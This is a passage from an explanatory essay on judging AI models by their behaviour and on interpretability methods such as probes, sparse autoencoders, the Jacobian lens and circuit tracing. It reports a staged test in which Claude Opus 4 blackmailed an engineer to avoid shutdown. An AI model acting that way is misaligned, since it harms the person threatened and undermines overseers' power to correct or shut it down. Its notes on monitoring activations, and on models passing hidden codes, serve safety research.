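So a horizon measured on tidy tasks may not carry over to ordinary work. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared METR-style horizons, which he estimated from models' scores on a benchmark index, with figures OpenAI and Google had published about work inside the companies. At 80 per cent success, his estimates were 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's. Some of the gap may come from requests nobody could fulfil, an objection Naam discusses. If more than a fifth of the requests at every length are impossible, no model can reach 80 per cent. But Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, also found a shortfall on a different set of real tasks. Six leading models tried work from the research group Epoch AI, and none met the standard Epoch expects of its employees.

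These results count against extrapolating from METR's chart, but not against judging by behaviour, because Naam and Hong corrected one behavioural measurement with others closer to the intended use and didn't need to examine a network's internals.

### Rating tasks by what they demand

A single number can't show why a model fails. Two tasks may each take a person an hour, one because it requires obscure chemistry and the other because it requires a long chain of deductions, and a model may be good at only one. Lexin Zhou and colleagues tried to separate such causes in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025).

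Researchers wrote 18 scales, each with a rubric that describes tasks at each level, from 0 (no demand) to 5 and above. Eleven scales cover abilities such as logical reasoning, attention and modelling other minds. Five cover areas of knowledge, and two cover how unusual a task is and how much work it involves. A language model, GPT-4o, applied the rubrics to about 16,000 questions from 20 existing benchmarks. A question about drug doses for a patient with kidney failure might get a 4 for applied knowledge, a 2 for quantitative reasoning and a 0 for spatial reasoning.

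Zhou and colleagues then build a profile of each AI model from its answers. For each scale, they plot the share of correct answers against the level of demand, leaving out questions that demand more on some other scale. The model's ability on that scale is the level at which it succeeds half the time. The profile is much like a time horizon, but with 18 values instead of one. To predict success on a new question, they rate its demands and pass the ratings to a simple statistical program trained on the model's earlier successes and failures.

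The predictions were right about 88 per cent of the time for well-known models such as GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 405B. That figure needs a baseline, because always predicting success would be right 80 per cent of the time for a model that answers 80 per cent of questions correctly. More tellingly, predictors that used the ratings beat predictors that worked directly from the text of the questions, and their advantage was greatest on types of task and whole benchmarks that they had not learned from. This partly answers the generality problem, because the ratings give a tested reason for treating two questions as alike, even if the tester doesn't know how the network answers either of them.

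However, the categories are human ones. A rubric would rate comparing 9.9 with 9.11 as very easy, and the predictions will fail without warning wherever such an easy-looking question is hard for a model. The study also covered only models answering set questions, which is very different from an agent working on its own for days.

### Average success and worst cases

Time horizons and ability profiles both describe how a model performs on average over a set of tasks. Such averages are useful to an employer deciding whether a model can take over some routine work, but much less useful to a safety tester, because a rare failure can cause most of the harm.

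Suppose a model makes no dangerous mistakes in 3,000 randomly chosen uses. A standard statistical rule puts the upper limit on its true error rate, with 95 per cent confidence, at about 3/n for n trials, or one in a thousand here. If people use the model a million times a day, up to a thousand dangerous mistakes a day would be consistent with that record. More trials would lower the limit. But the rule holds only if future uses resemble the sample, and someone trying to misuse a model picks the inputs most likely to make it fail.

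An average can also mislead about dangerous abilities. In the table above, the agent with the two-hour horizon has a 6 per cent chance of completing a 32-hour task, which might be breaking into a bank. Even a low success rate helps an attacker who can keep retrying, but only if the attempts are roughly independent, and attempts at the same task often aren't. METR found that on tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, close to GPT-5's horizon of two hours and 17 minutes, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. The curve doesn't show whether breaking into a particular bank is a task the agent would complete on the first attempt or one it might still fail after fifty.

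METR adjusts an agent's tools and prompts on a small set of practice tasks before measuring its performance, so its scores aren't just what a casual user would get. A determined attacker may still get more out of the model, so testers who care about the worst case have to search for it. The case for relying on behaviour is strong when predicting ordinary performance, but how far testers can trust a search that finds nothing is a separate question.

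### Is the black box a distraction?

Some critics go further and say that trying to look inside AI systems draws attention or effort away from better ways of judging them. In the Tech Policy Press article on the "black box myth", Eryk Salvaggio argues that talk of mysterious machines hides ordinary decisions by companies. In one of his examples, Anthropic tested Claude Opus 4 by having it act as an assistant at an invented company. The model read emails saying that an engineer planned to shut it down and hinting that he was having an affair, and 84 per cent of its responses involved blackmail. News reports linked this to the black box. Salvaggio replies that the testers had written a scene with only two possible outcomes, blackmail or shutdown, and the model continued the story.

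Salvaggio wants companies to disclose their training data, how they selected it, and the hidden instructions they add to users' messages. He writes that when Elon Musk's company released its chatbot Grok as a "truth-seeking" AI, a line of plain English in those instructions set it apart. He recalls that campaigners against opaque lending software once wanted to know what data the banks used and had no interest in the mathematics.

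Salvaggio is right that publishing a prompt requires no interpretability research, and disclosure can explain much of what a chatbot does. But it won't reveal everything the chatbot can do. The Allen Institute for AI publishes the training data, code and weights of its OLMo models, yet researchers still have to test the models to learn their abilities. The blackmail result is still a concern even though the scenario was staged. An assistant with real access to email could send the same message in a similar situation, and the harm to the engineer would be the same even if the assistant was continuing a story. The staging makes it hard to say how often that would happen outside a test.

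In *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, and the writer Laura Hiscott object instead to working from the bottom up, explaining a network neuron by neuron and circuit by circuit. Large networks are complex systems, they argue, like brains or the weather, and scientists seldom understand such systems by adding up their smallest parts. Weather forecasters, for example, track fronts and pressure systems rather than molecules. A model's abilities are spread over an enormous number of weights, and an explanation short enough for a person to grasp would probably leave out most of what matters. Hendrycks and Hiscott add that years of well-funded work have produced little of practical use, and they cite several methods that disappointed when researchers examined them closely.

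If they are right, waiting for a full mechanistic account before judging any model would mean waiting indefinitely. But an investigator may need only part of it. Transluce's researchers traced the mistake about 9.11 to activations linked with dates and Bible verses without explaining the rest of the network. Google DeepMind conceded much of the criticism when it moved from complete reverse-engineering to practical problems, but it kept the partial explanations.

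Hendrycks and Hiscott don't recommend relying on behaviour alone either. They favour working from the top down, looking for patterns across many neurons that correspond to a concept such as honesty, then using those patterns to monitor or steer the model. This requires access to the model's activations, so a tester who has only its inputs and outputs can't do it.

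## How concepts are found in a network's activations

People who think a network can be read first argue that its intermediate results must be in the residual stream, the set of vectors through which its layers pass information to one another. Suppose a model has to complete the sentence "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". Unless it has memorised the answer, it must work out that the animal is a spider before it can get to eight legs. Neither the prompt nor the answer mentions spiders. If the model takes this step, something in the residual stream must represent the spider, because the layers have only that stream to pass information through.

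In *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026), a set of reviews that Anthropic invited, Neel Nanda expects many concepts to have a consistent pattern because many parts of the network use them. Given "Michael Jordan plays the sport of", a model retrieves "basketball" and other facts, such as "Chicago", while processing the word "Jordan", before it reaches the word "sport". Any part of the network that later uses one of these facts must be able to read it, so a shared format is efficient. A concept that only one part writes and only one other part reads may have no shared format, which would make it harder for researchers to find.

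An investigator who found the concept "spider" in the activation vectors could tell that a model had taken this step and not just memorised "8". Most methods for finding concepts assume that a concept corresponds to a direction in the activations. A direction is a list of numbers v with as many entries as the activation vector x, and the weighted sum v · x measures how much of v is present in x. The methods differ in how they find these directions and in how well they show that the model uses them.

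### Probes

A probe is a simple classifier that researchers train to read one property from activations. The usual kind computes a weighted sum and squeezes it into a probability with a sigmoid function:

p = σ(w · x + b), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z))

Suppose researchers want to detect whether a passage is in Spanish. They run a few thousand labelled passages through the model and save the vector x for the last token at a middle layer. Keeping the language model's weights fixed, they adjust w and b step by step to make p high for the Spanish passages and low for the others. Finally, they test the probe on passages they did not use to train it.

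Real activation vectors have thousands of numbers, but three are enough to show the arithmetic. Suppose training produced w = (1.5, 0.5, −1) and b = −0.5. For a passage with x = (2, −1, 0.5), the weighted sum is 3 − 0.5 − 0.5 − 0.5 = 1.5, which the sigmoid turns into a probability of 82 per cent. For a passage with x = (−1, 1, 0.5), the sum is −2 and the probability is 12 per cent.

Probes take little compute, and researchers have found a great deal with them. In their survey, Barez and colleagues place the method's peak between 2016 and 2019, when many studies recovered grammatical categories, the roles of words in a sentence or the sentence's length from a layer's activations. They also warn researchers to be careful about what they conclude from the presence of information in a network.

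An accurate probe shows that the property can be worked out from the activations, but the model may never use that information. When a model does a sum, for example, its activations may record whether the question was in capital letters, and a probe could detect this perfectly even though it makes no difference to the answer. The probe may also have learned something that merely accompanies the property, such as mentions of Madrid. A complicated probe may itself compute the property rather than read it from the activations, so researchers prefer simple ones. In 2019, John Hewitt and Percy Liang proposed checking for this by giving each word an arbitrary label and training the same kind of probe to predict the labels. If that probe succeeds, the original probe's success on the real property is only weak evidence about the language model.

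### Testing whether the model uses a direction

To find out whether a direction matters to the output, researchers change it and let the remaining layers run as usual. If v is a direction of length one, they can remove it from the activations, add more of it, or replace it with another direction u:

Remove: x′ = x − (v · x)v

Add: x′ = x + αv

Replace: x′ = x − (v · x)v + (v · x)u

After the removal, v · x′ is zero, so any part of the network that reads along v receives no signal. If the model then fails at tasks that need the concept but still manages the others, the direction probably contributed to how the model used the concept. Replacement is a stricter test because it should produce a specific result. Removing "spider" could spoil the answer in many ways, but replacing it with "ant" should change the answer to 6.

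Any large enough change will disrupt a network, so as a control, researchers change a random direction by the same amount and compare the results. A very large α can also push the activations to values that never occur in ordinary use. The result then shows what the direction could cause rather than what it normally does. If removing a direction has no effect, the result is ambiguous, because the network may hold the same information in another form.

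### Superposition and sparse autoencoders

Probes and replacements both require researchers to choose a concept in advance. Researchers looking for something hidden in a model need a method that can also find concepts nobody thought to look for. Examining what activates each neuron often fails to isolate a single concept, because many neurons are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated things. The same neuron may be active for legal text, DNA sequences and Hebrew.

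In 2022 Nelson Elhage and colleagues at Anthropic proposed an explanation called the superposition hypothesis. The world contains far more concepts than a network has neurons, but only a few are relevant to any one piece of text. A network can therefore represent each concept as a direction that spans many neurons, and these directions can overlap.

A vector of two numbers has room for only two directions at right angles. Three concepts can share that space if their directions are 120 degrees apart, which makes the dot product of any two −0.5. If only the first concept is present, reading along the three directions gives 1, −0.5 and −0.5. A neuron-like function that turns negative numbers into zero then recovers the correct values of 1, 0 and 0. If the first two concepts are present together, the readings are 0.5, 0.5 and −1, and the function returns 0.5, 0.5 and 0, so both concepts are read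 at half their true strength. Overlap therefore causes little error as long as few concepts are active at once. It also causes less error in larger spaces, because random directions there overlap less. In the 768-number residual stream of the smallest GPT-2, two random directions typically have a dot product of only about 0.04.

Superposition would explain why neurons are polysemantic, but polysemantic neurons don't prove that superposition occurs. Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire argues that neurons can be understood without it.

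If the hypothesis is right, the task is to recover many overlapping directions from the activations alone. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second, small network that researchers train for this purpose. It has an encoder, which turns the activation vector x into a much longer list of feature activations f, and a decoder, which tries to rebuild x from that list:

f = ReLU(W_enc x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec f + b_dec

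ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Each column of W_dec is the direction of one feature, so the decoder adds up the directions of the active features in proportion to their strengths. Training minimises a loss with two parts:

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σᵢ fᵢ

The first part penalises errors in the rebuilt vector. The second penalises the total activity of the features, and λ sets how much that matters. (Researchers also fix the lengths of the directions, or the autoencoder could evade the penalty by making the features tiny and the directions long.)

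The three directions in the plane show why the penalty is necessary. They add up to zero, so an activation equal to one unit of the second direction also equals one unit of the first plus two of the second plus one of the third. Both lists rebuild the activation perfectly, but the penalty is λ for the short list and 4λ for the long one. Training therefore favours the short list, which contains only the right concept.

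Researchers have to work out what each of an autoencoder's features represents. They read the texts that activate a feature most strongly, or have a language model do it, and guess what the texts have in common. They can then test the guess by changing the feature's value. In 2023 Anthropic's researchers broke down a layer of 512 neurons in a very small model into more than 4,000 features. The following year they applied the method to Claude 3 Sonnet, which produced the 30 million features that Amodei mentions. One feature responded to the Golden Gate Bridge, in several languages and in photographs. When the researchers fixed it at ten times its highest normal value, the model wrote that it was the bridge. Other features responded to bugs in code, flattery and deception.

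The bridge experiment showed that a feature found without labels could control what a commercial model wrote about, though the feature was set to a strength that never occurs naturally. The autoencoder's rebuilt activations also differ from the originals, and researchers disagree about how much the difference matters.

### The Jacobian lens

In July 2026, Anthropic's researchers published a way of finding directions that takes less compute. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., 2026) calls it the Jacobian lens, or J-lens. It gives every token in the model's vocabulary its own direction at each layer, so each direction is already labeled with its token.

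The method improves on an older one, the logit lens. A model uses a fixed table of numbers, U, to turn its final vector into scores. The logit lens applies U to the vector at a middle layer, as if it were the final one. This works fairly well near the end of the network but badly in earlier layers, because they may represent the same concept along different directions.

The J-lens first converts the earlier vector into the form that the last layer uses. For a given prompt, researchers calculate how a tiny change in each number of x, at one token, would change each number in the final vectors at that token and all the later ones. The table of these rates of change is called a Jacobian. They average it over token positions and over a thousand prompts:

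J = average of ∂(final vector at token t′) / ∂(x at token t), for t′ ≥ t

Apart from some rescaling, the scores for all the words are then U J x. The score for one word k is the weighted sum vₖ · x, where vₖ is that word's row of the table UJ. A probe uses the same arithmetic, but here the weights come from measuring how activations affect what the model goes on to write, rather than from labeled examples.

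Averaging is essential because a direction might raise the probability of "spider" in a single prompt for a reason specific to that sentence. A direction that raises it on average across a thousand prompts, at later tokens as well as the next one, is more likely to represent spiders. Nanda's commentary reports that ten prompts work almost as well as a thousand, and that most of the measured improvement over the logit lens comes from including the later tokens.

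Another older method, the tuned lens, also converts earlier vectors into the final form, but it learns the conversion by predicting the model's output. Gurnee and colleagues found that it tends to skip the intermediate steps and show the answer. This is because a method based on prediction can't distinguish a concept from its usual consequence, which also makes probes hard to interpret. If "spider" regularly leads to "8", an activation that contains "spider" also predicts "8". In *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts*, Yan, Ding and colleagues (2026) analyse the J-lens mathematically as an estimate of the model's expected future outputs, and propose a change that makes it better at finding correct intermediate concepts.

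Only about 25 of the word directions are active above chance at any one token and layer. Gurnee and colleagues call the set of activations that can be built from a few of these directions the J-space. The J-space accounts for less than a tenth of the variation in the activations. In roughly the first third of the network, the listed words make no sense, and in the last few layers they are mostly the model's next word. In the layers between, they often refer to things that appear in neither the prompt nor the output.

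### Replacing one word with another

Most of the experiments used Claude Sonnet 4.5. For the sentence about the animal that spins webs, "spider" appears on the list at the middle layers. The researchers exchanged the amounts of "spider" and "ant" in the activations, left everything else alone and let the model finish. It answered 6 instead of 8. They made the same kind of exchange in other prompts:

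| Task | Replacement | Answer before | Answer after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legs on the animal that spins webs | spider → ant | 8 | 6 |
| Capital of France | France → China | Paris | Beijing |
| Continent of France | France → China | Europe | Asia |
| A famous author in the language of a Spanish passage | Spanish → French | García Márquez | Victor Hugo |
| Continue the Spanish passage | Spanish → French | Spanish text | Spanish text |

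The edits work less reliably on average than in the examples. On 50 questions that required an unstated intermediate step, replacing the step produced the matching new answer in 70 per cent of cases for Sonnet 4.5 and for the larger Opus 4.5, and in 54 per cent for the smaller Haiku 4.5. The French example also tests whether one edit works for many different questions. Across sixteen kinds of question about countries, months, animals and numbers, this kind of edit produced the right new answer in 76 of 192 trials, and in 101 when the researchers doubled its strength. It worked best for countries and worst for number words. Most failures occurred when the original word had been only weakly present.

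The direction for "spider" might contain some of the direction for "8", in which case the experiment would have replaced the answer rather than a step towards it. To check this, Gurnee and colleagues compared replacing the step with replacing the answer at different depths in the network. Replacing the step took effect about 17 per cent earlier, as it should if the model uses "spider" to work out "8".

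The order of a model's steps is easiest to see in arithmetic. The researchers gave Opus 4.5 the problem (4 + 17) × 2 + 7 and had it answer immediately. Across successive layers, the top of the list was first 21, then 42, and finally the answer, 49. They also told Sonnet 4.5 to work out 3² − 2 while copying a sentence about an old painting. At a token in the middle of the word "crookedly", the list included "nine" and, some layers later, "seven". The copied sentence showed no sign of the arithmetic.

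The researchers also used the lens to find plans. Given a line of verse ending in "night", Sonnet 4.5 completed the couplet with "the coming fight", and "fight" was on the lens's list before the model began the second line. When the researchers replaced "fight" with "light", the line ended in "morning light". The word before the rhyme changed too, so the model was choosing words to suit an ending it had not yet written.

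One experiment combined the lens with probes. For each unstated step, the researchers built an ordinary probe direction by averaging the activations for prompts that implied the concept and subtracting the average for all the concepts. They then split the direction into a part made of J-lens directions, which held 10 to 15 per cent of its variance, and the remainder. Replacing the J-lens part changed the answer in 61 per cent of 90 prompts. Replacing the remainder changed it in 28 per cent, which fell to 6 per cent when the researchers also stopped the concept from re-entering the J-space. Most of the variance in the probe direction therefore had little to do with how the model reached its answer, which should worry anyone who relies on probes alone.

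### Removing the directions

The Spanish passage in the table shows a limit to what the lens can find. "Spanish" was on the list during every task, but replacing it with "French" changed the answers only when the model had to name the language or reason from it. The model still wrote fluent Spanish and detected when the researchers had inserted a French sentence into the passage. It must have used another representation of the language for those tasks.

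The list sometimes leaves out information that the model must be using. When Sonnet 4.5 continued a text with lines of fixed width, it broke the lines in about the right place, which requires keeping track of their length, but no numbers appeared on the list. When the researchers asked how long a line was, numbers did appear, and replacing them changed the answer.

Gurnee and colleagues then tried removing almost all of the J-space. At each token, over a range of layers, they removed the ten most active word directions, except those for words the model was about to write. With the widest range of layers, accuracy on questions with an unstated step fell from nearly perfect to nearly zero. The model's translations, summaries and sonnets became worse than those of an intact Haiku 4.5. But it still wrote fluently, and its scores barely changed on multiple-choice questions, judging grammar and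 finding answers in a passage. Its performance on school mathematics problems fell much less when it could write out its working, presumably because the text then held the intermediate results.

As with tests, a word's presence on the list is stronger evidence than its absence. A model may act on a dangerous idea that never appears there, through a well-practised process that bypasses these directions. Gurnee and colleagues do not claim that monitoring the J-space is enough.

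Because each direction belongs to a single token, the format also splits a concept such as "prompt injection" into two separate words, if it shows it at all. A list containing "spider", "legs" and "eight" doesn't show how the three are related. Zvi Mowshowitz's *No Space Like J-Space* quotes a researcher called Antra, who points out that a disposition such as a choice of tone slightly shifts the probabilities of thousands of words, so it never puts any one of them at the top of the list.

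### Is the result built in?

The term "global workspace" comes from a theory of consciousness in which the brain makes a small selection of information available to many specialised processes at once. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) presents the J-space as playing a similar role in Claude. This comparison drew most of the criticism. The Intrinsic Perspective's *Anthropic runs like Wile E. Coyote into the brick wall of consciousness research* objects that the lens selects activations by their effect on the model's output, so it is unsurprising that the model can report them or that they feed into its reasoning. Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge that even the plain logit lens finds much of the same structure. An AI researcher commenting on the article attributes the rest to training, since any network that learns to chain steps efficiently should end up with a small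 set of reusable directions for the intermediate results.

Nanda gives almost the same explanation, but as a reason to believe the finding. A model that represents the concept of basketball will often go on to output "basketball", so training favors aligning the shared direction with the word. He takes no strong position on the comparison with the brain. He is persuaded because the researchers could change steps that appear in neither the input nor the output and get the predicted answers. He also looked for simpler explanations. For instance, "France" and "Paris" might share a general direction for Frenchness, so that changing one changes the other without any chain of reasoning. Replacing the country and replacing the capital should then work equally well at the same layers, but in Claude they didn't.

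The selective effects also count against the charge that the result is built in. The definition of the lens guarantees that adding "French" makes the word "French" more likely, but not that the same edit will replace García Márquez with Victor Hugo while the model keeps writing in Spanish. The argument from training may well make the finding less surprising, but an investigator who wants to read a network doesn't need it to be surprising. If there is good reason to expect readable directions in any capable model, it is safer to rely on them in the next one.

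The evidence from other models is weaker. With two junior researchers, Nanda repeated several experiments on Qwen 3.6 27B, a much smaller open-weight model. Swaps between languages worked, and instructions to hold a concept in mind had a moderate effect. The experiments on poetry and arithmetic failed, perhaps because of mistakes or because the model was less able. On questions with an unstated step, replacing the answer worked better than replacing the step, so the simpler explanation may be correct for the questions that Qwen could do. The Intrinsic Perspective also cites early runs in which open models lacked the sharp division between early, middle and late layers seen in Sonnet 4.5, and Nanda found it blurrier in Qwen. Models other than Claude seem to have word directions too, but the evidence for the tidy account of how a model uses them comes mainly from Anthropic's own models.

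### Descriptions in sentences

Some researchers have tried training a language model to describe activations in sentences instead of single words. In *Activation Oracles*, Adam Karvonen and colleagues (2025) trained models, which they call oracles, to answer questions about activations. They inserted an activation vector from the model under study into the oracle's residual stream, at a placeholder in the prompt, and followed it with a question in plain English, such as whether the text was in Spanish or what instructions the model had received. They trained the oracle on questions whose answers they knew, and also on guessing the text surrounding the passage that produced the vector.

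To check an oracle, researchers need a secret that they know but the visible text doesn't reveal. The models Karvonen and colleagues used included some trained to give hints about a secret word without ever saying it. The oracles had never been trained on activations from models altered in this way, yet they could often identify what the extra training had added, and the best of them did better than earlier methods on three of four tests. Such a check can't establish that an oracle is right about a secret nobody knows, because an oracle is a language model and can still produce a plausible answer when the activation contains little relevant information.

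Anthropic's natural language autoencoders (2026) have a check that needs no known answers. One model writes a description of an activation vector, and another has to rebuild the vector from the description alone. Training rewards the pair for getting close to the original. The principle is that of a sparse autoencoder, with a passage of English in place of the list of features. If x̂ is the rebuilt vector and x̄ the average activation, researchers can score the descriptions by

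1 − ‖x − x̂‖² / ‖x − x̄‖²,

which is 1 for a perfect reconstruction and 0 for one no better than always guessing the average.

A high score shows that the description carries information about the activation, but not that every statement in it is true. If a description says that the user is an angry customer from Ohio, the anger may account for the whole score and the Ohio detail may be made up. The two models could also come to use certain phrases as a private code whose meanings a human reader would miss. Investigators can test a statement by changing it, rebuilding the vector from the edited description, and putting the new vector into the original model to see whether the output changes accordingly. Gurnee and colleagues think such methods can express relationships that the J-lens can't, but require far more resources and are more likely to confabulate.

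Anthropic compared several methods by giving them to an automated investigator as tools for explaining odd behaviour in models. The J-lens did somewhat better than sparse autoencoders and about as well as natural language autoencoders on some kinds of cases, though worse on others. Nanda found this encouraging but was not confident that the reference explanations were correct, because they depended on natural language autoencoders. He also noted that the J-lens and natural language autoencoders may share errors, since both rely on how the model's activations correspond to words.

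## How a concept is traced to the weights that compute it

Even a correct description of an activation doesn't explain how the network produced it or what the network does with it next. When Gurnee and colleagues replaced "spider" with "ant", the answer changed, which showed that later layers use the concept to work out the number of legs. The experiment didn't identify the weights that wrote "spider" into the residual stream or the ones that read it and turned it into an 8. An investigator who doesn't know which weights are involved has little basis for predicting when the same step will happen again.

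The weights do contain this information. Neuron j adds aⱼvⱼ to the stream, and neuron k in a later layer takes a weighted sum of the stream using its own weights wₖ. Leaving aside some rescaling, neuron j therefore contributes

aⱼ × (vⱼ · wₖ)

directly to neuron k's input. The dot product is the connecting weight, which is the same for every text. The activation determines how much the connection matters for the text at hand. If the activation is 2 and the connecting weight is 0.3, neuron j raises neuron k's input by 0.6.

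Doing this for every pair of neurons would produce a huge wiring diagram. The smallest GPT-2 has 36,864 neurons and about 620 million pairs in different layers, not counting the routes through attention heads. The diagram would also be hard to read if, as many researchers believe, a typical neuron responds to several unrelated things.

### A network explained in full

Neither problem was serious in the network that Neel Nanda, Lawrence Chan and colleagues analysed in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023). It was a single-layer transformer that only added two numbers from 0 to 112 and gave the remainder after dividing the sum by 113. For 100 and 50, the answer is 37. Nanda and colleagues trained it on 30 per cent of the 12,769 possible pairs. After long training it also got nearly all the other pairs right, so it must have learned a method.

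The network turned out to use trigonometry. It represents each number as a position on a circle, like an hour on a clock. On an ordinary clock, 8 is at 240 degrees and 7 is at 210. They add up to 450 degrees, which is a full turn plus 90, and 90 degrees is 3 o'clock. Because a full turn leads back to the same position, adding the angles gives the remainder without a separate step.

Nanda and colleagues found each stage of this calculation in the weights. Let θ be the angle between one number and the next. The table that converts tokens into vectors contains cos θa and sin θa for every number a. The attention heads and neurons multiply and combine these to get the position of the sum:

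cos θ(a + b) = cos θa cos θb − sin θa sin θb

A similar formula gives the sine. The output weights contain cos θc and sin θc for every possible answer c, and use them to compute a score:

cos θ(a + b − c) = cos θ(a + b) cos θc + sin θ(a + b) sin θc

The score is highest, at 1, when c is the right answer. If the numbers went round the circle only once, they would be 3.2 degrees apart, and a wrong answer next to the right one would score 0.998. The network avoids such near-ties by using five circles with different spacings and adding up the scores. On one of these circles, consecutive numbers are about 112 degrees apart, and that same wrong answer scores −0.37.

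Removing any one of the five circles made the network's predictions worse, while removing everything else made them better. Like an engineer's argument about a multiplying circuit, the explanation covers all the pairs, including those nobody tried. People who think language models are impossible to assess say we lack this kind of knowledge about them. But Nanda and colleagues studied a network with one task, and they could recognise the mathematics it used. A language model does many tasks with the same weights, and nobody knows in advance what its methods look like.

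### Replacing the neurons with readable parts

For larger models, Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda explored transcoders in 2024. A transcoder is a second network that researchers train to produce the same output as an MLP block when given the same input. It has many more hidden units than the block but uses only a few of them at a time. Researchers call these hidden units features, as they do with a sparse autoencoder.

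A sparse autoencoder rewrites the activations at one point in the network, whereas a transcoder replaces the calculation between two points. Each transcoder feature therefore has weights that read from the residual stream and weights that write to it. Without a transcoder, an investigator might have to trace the concept "spider" through thousands of neurons in an MLP block, each with its own nonlinear function.

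Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, built a method on a variant called the cross-layer transcoder. Its features read from the stream at one layer and can write to the output of that layer's MLP and every later one. If x(ℓ) is the stream at layer ℓ, the feature activations a(ℓ) and the imitated MLP output ŷ(ℓ) are

a(ℓ) = JumpReLU(W_enc(ℓ) x(ℓ))

ŷ(ℓ) = Σ W_dec(m→ℓ) a(m), adding up all layers m ≤ ℓ

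JumpReLU sets everything below a threshold to zero. Training penalises differences between the predicted output ŷ and the real output, and it also penalises using many features at once. The largest transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from October 2024, has 30 million features, of which about 235 are active at a typical token. Its reconstruction error is about 22 per cent.

Ameisen and colleagues replace all the MLP blocks with the transcoder and call the result a replacement model. In an 18-layer test model, the replacement's top choice for the next token matched the original's in half of cases. They tested only tokens that the original got right with less than 80 per cent confidence, because easier tokens would have raised the score. This match rate is too low for the replacement to stand in for the original, so they adjust the replacement for each prompt they study.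 They run the original model, add back whatever the transcoder missed at each point, and hold the attention patterns and rescaling at their values from that run. The adjustments guarantee that the outputs match exactly, so the match isn't evidence that the two models take the same steps.

### From contributions to a graph

These adjustments make the arithmetic simple. A feature s contributes to a later feature t

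aₛ × wₛₜ,

which is the neuron formula from before. Here the connecting weight wₛₜ adds up all the direct routes from what s writes to what t reads, including those on which attention heads carry information from one token to another. Adding up everything that flows into t gives its input exactly. Suppose that a "Texas" feature has an input of 5, of which 4 comes from features for "Dallas". Then the researchers can say that "Dallas" supplied 80 per cent of it.

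They draw the result as an attribution graph. Its nodes are the tokens of the prompt, the active features, the corrections for what the transcoder missed, and the candidate outputs. Its links are the contributions. A short prompt can produce millions of links, so the researchers keep only the nodes with the most influence on the output. To measure influence, they ignore the signs of the contributions and scale them so that those flowing into each node add up to one. If A is the table of scaled contributions, the influence along paths of every length is

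A + A² + A³ + … = (I − A)⁻¹ − I.

For example, if "Dallas" supplies 0.8 of the input to "Texas", and "Texas" supplies 0.5 of the input to "say Austin", the path through "Texas" contributes 0.4. A direct link of 0.1 from "Dallas" to "say Austin" would bring the total influence to 0.5.

Pruning typically cuts the number of nodes tenfold and loses about 20 per cent of the explained behaviour. The pruned diagram may still have hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of links, so the researchers group features that do the same job on that prompt. When the test model made an acronym from a title containing "Digital", three features responded to different forms of the word, but only its first letter mattered for the acronym. The researchers tried to automate the grouping but found no method good enough, so they do it by hand. A different researcher might therefore draw a somewhat different diagram.

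The graph describes the replacement model, so it provides only hypotheses about the original. To test them, the researchers suppress a group of features in the original model, or push them to the opposite of their usual values, and check whether later features and the output change as the graph predicts. Across many pairs of features, the influence shown in the graph and the measured effect of switching off the earlier feature had a rank correlation of 0.72, where 1 would mean the two rankings matched exactly. The graph is therefore a useful guide to the original model, though it will sometimes be wrong.

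The method also doesn't explain how the attention patterns are computed, so a graph can show that information moved from "Dallas" to the end of the sentence, but not why an attention head attended to "Dallas". According to Lindsey, Nanda and McGrath, researchers at Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Goodfire, EleutherAI and Decode have since worked together to replicate and extend the method.

### From Dallas to Austin

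Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues applied circuit tracing to Claude 3.5 Haiku in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), and found it satisfying for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. In one of the successful cases, the model completed "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". It might have worked out that Dallas is in Texas and then recalled the capital of Texas, or memorised a similar sentence.

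The graph contained both kinds of route. Features for "Dallas" activated features for "Texas". The word "capital" activated features that favour naming some capital or other, and together with "Texas" these led to "Austin". A more direct connection also ran from "Dallas" to "Austin". The researchers then tested the two-step route in the original model:

| Change to the model | Effect |
|---|---|
| Suppress "Dallas" | "Texas" weakens, "say a capital" barely changes, and the model names other state capitals |
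| Suppress "capital" | "say a capital" weakens and "Texas" barely changes |
| Suppress "say a capital" | The model completes the sentence with something other than a capital |
| Replace "Texas" with "California" | The model answers "Sacramento" |

The researchers took the "California" features from a separate prompt about Oakland, so the later steps could use features from a different prompt. Some replacements that weren't US states also worked, but they needed a stronger intervention.

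*Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* argues that graphs of this kind can misrepresent the steps a network takes. In a toy network whose workings were known, a cross-layer transcoder could rewrite a chain of steps as a sum of one-step shortcuts. The penalty for using many features can encourage this, because a feature that writes to every later layer can skip the steps in between. Ameisen and colleagues had seen something similar with the analogy "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:". A transcoder limited to one layer at a time showed a path of seven "Copenhagen" features, but the cross-layer version collapsed them into the first layer and hid a loop in which "Copenhagen" and "Denmark" features reinforced one another.

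This bias would tend to hide the "Texas" step, so it doesn't explain why the researchers found it. But it makes the shortcut from "Dallas" to "Austin" harder to interpret, since some of that connection may be a longer chain that the transcoder has reduced to a single step. A graph that shows only a shortcut therefore isn't enough to show that the model has memorised the answer.

The method can also help show whether a model gave a good answer for a good reason. Lindsey and colleagues told a model about a woman 30 weeks pregnant with high blood pressure, pain under the ribs and abnormal liver tests, and asked which other symptom a doctor should ask about. The model suggested visual disturbances. Features for preeclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy, led to this answer, although the prompt never mentioned the condition. When the researchers suppressed those features, the model suggested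 loss of appetite instead, which fits the gallbladder and bile-duct problems that the graph had shown as the alternative diagnosis.

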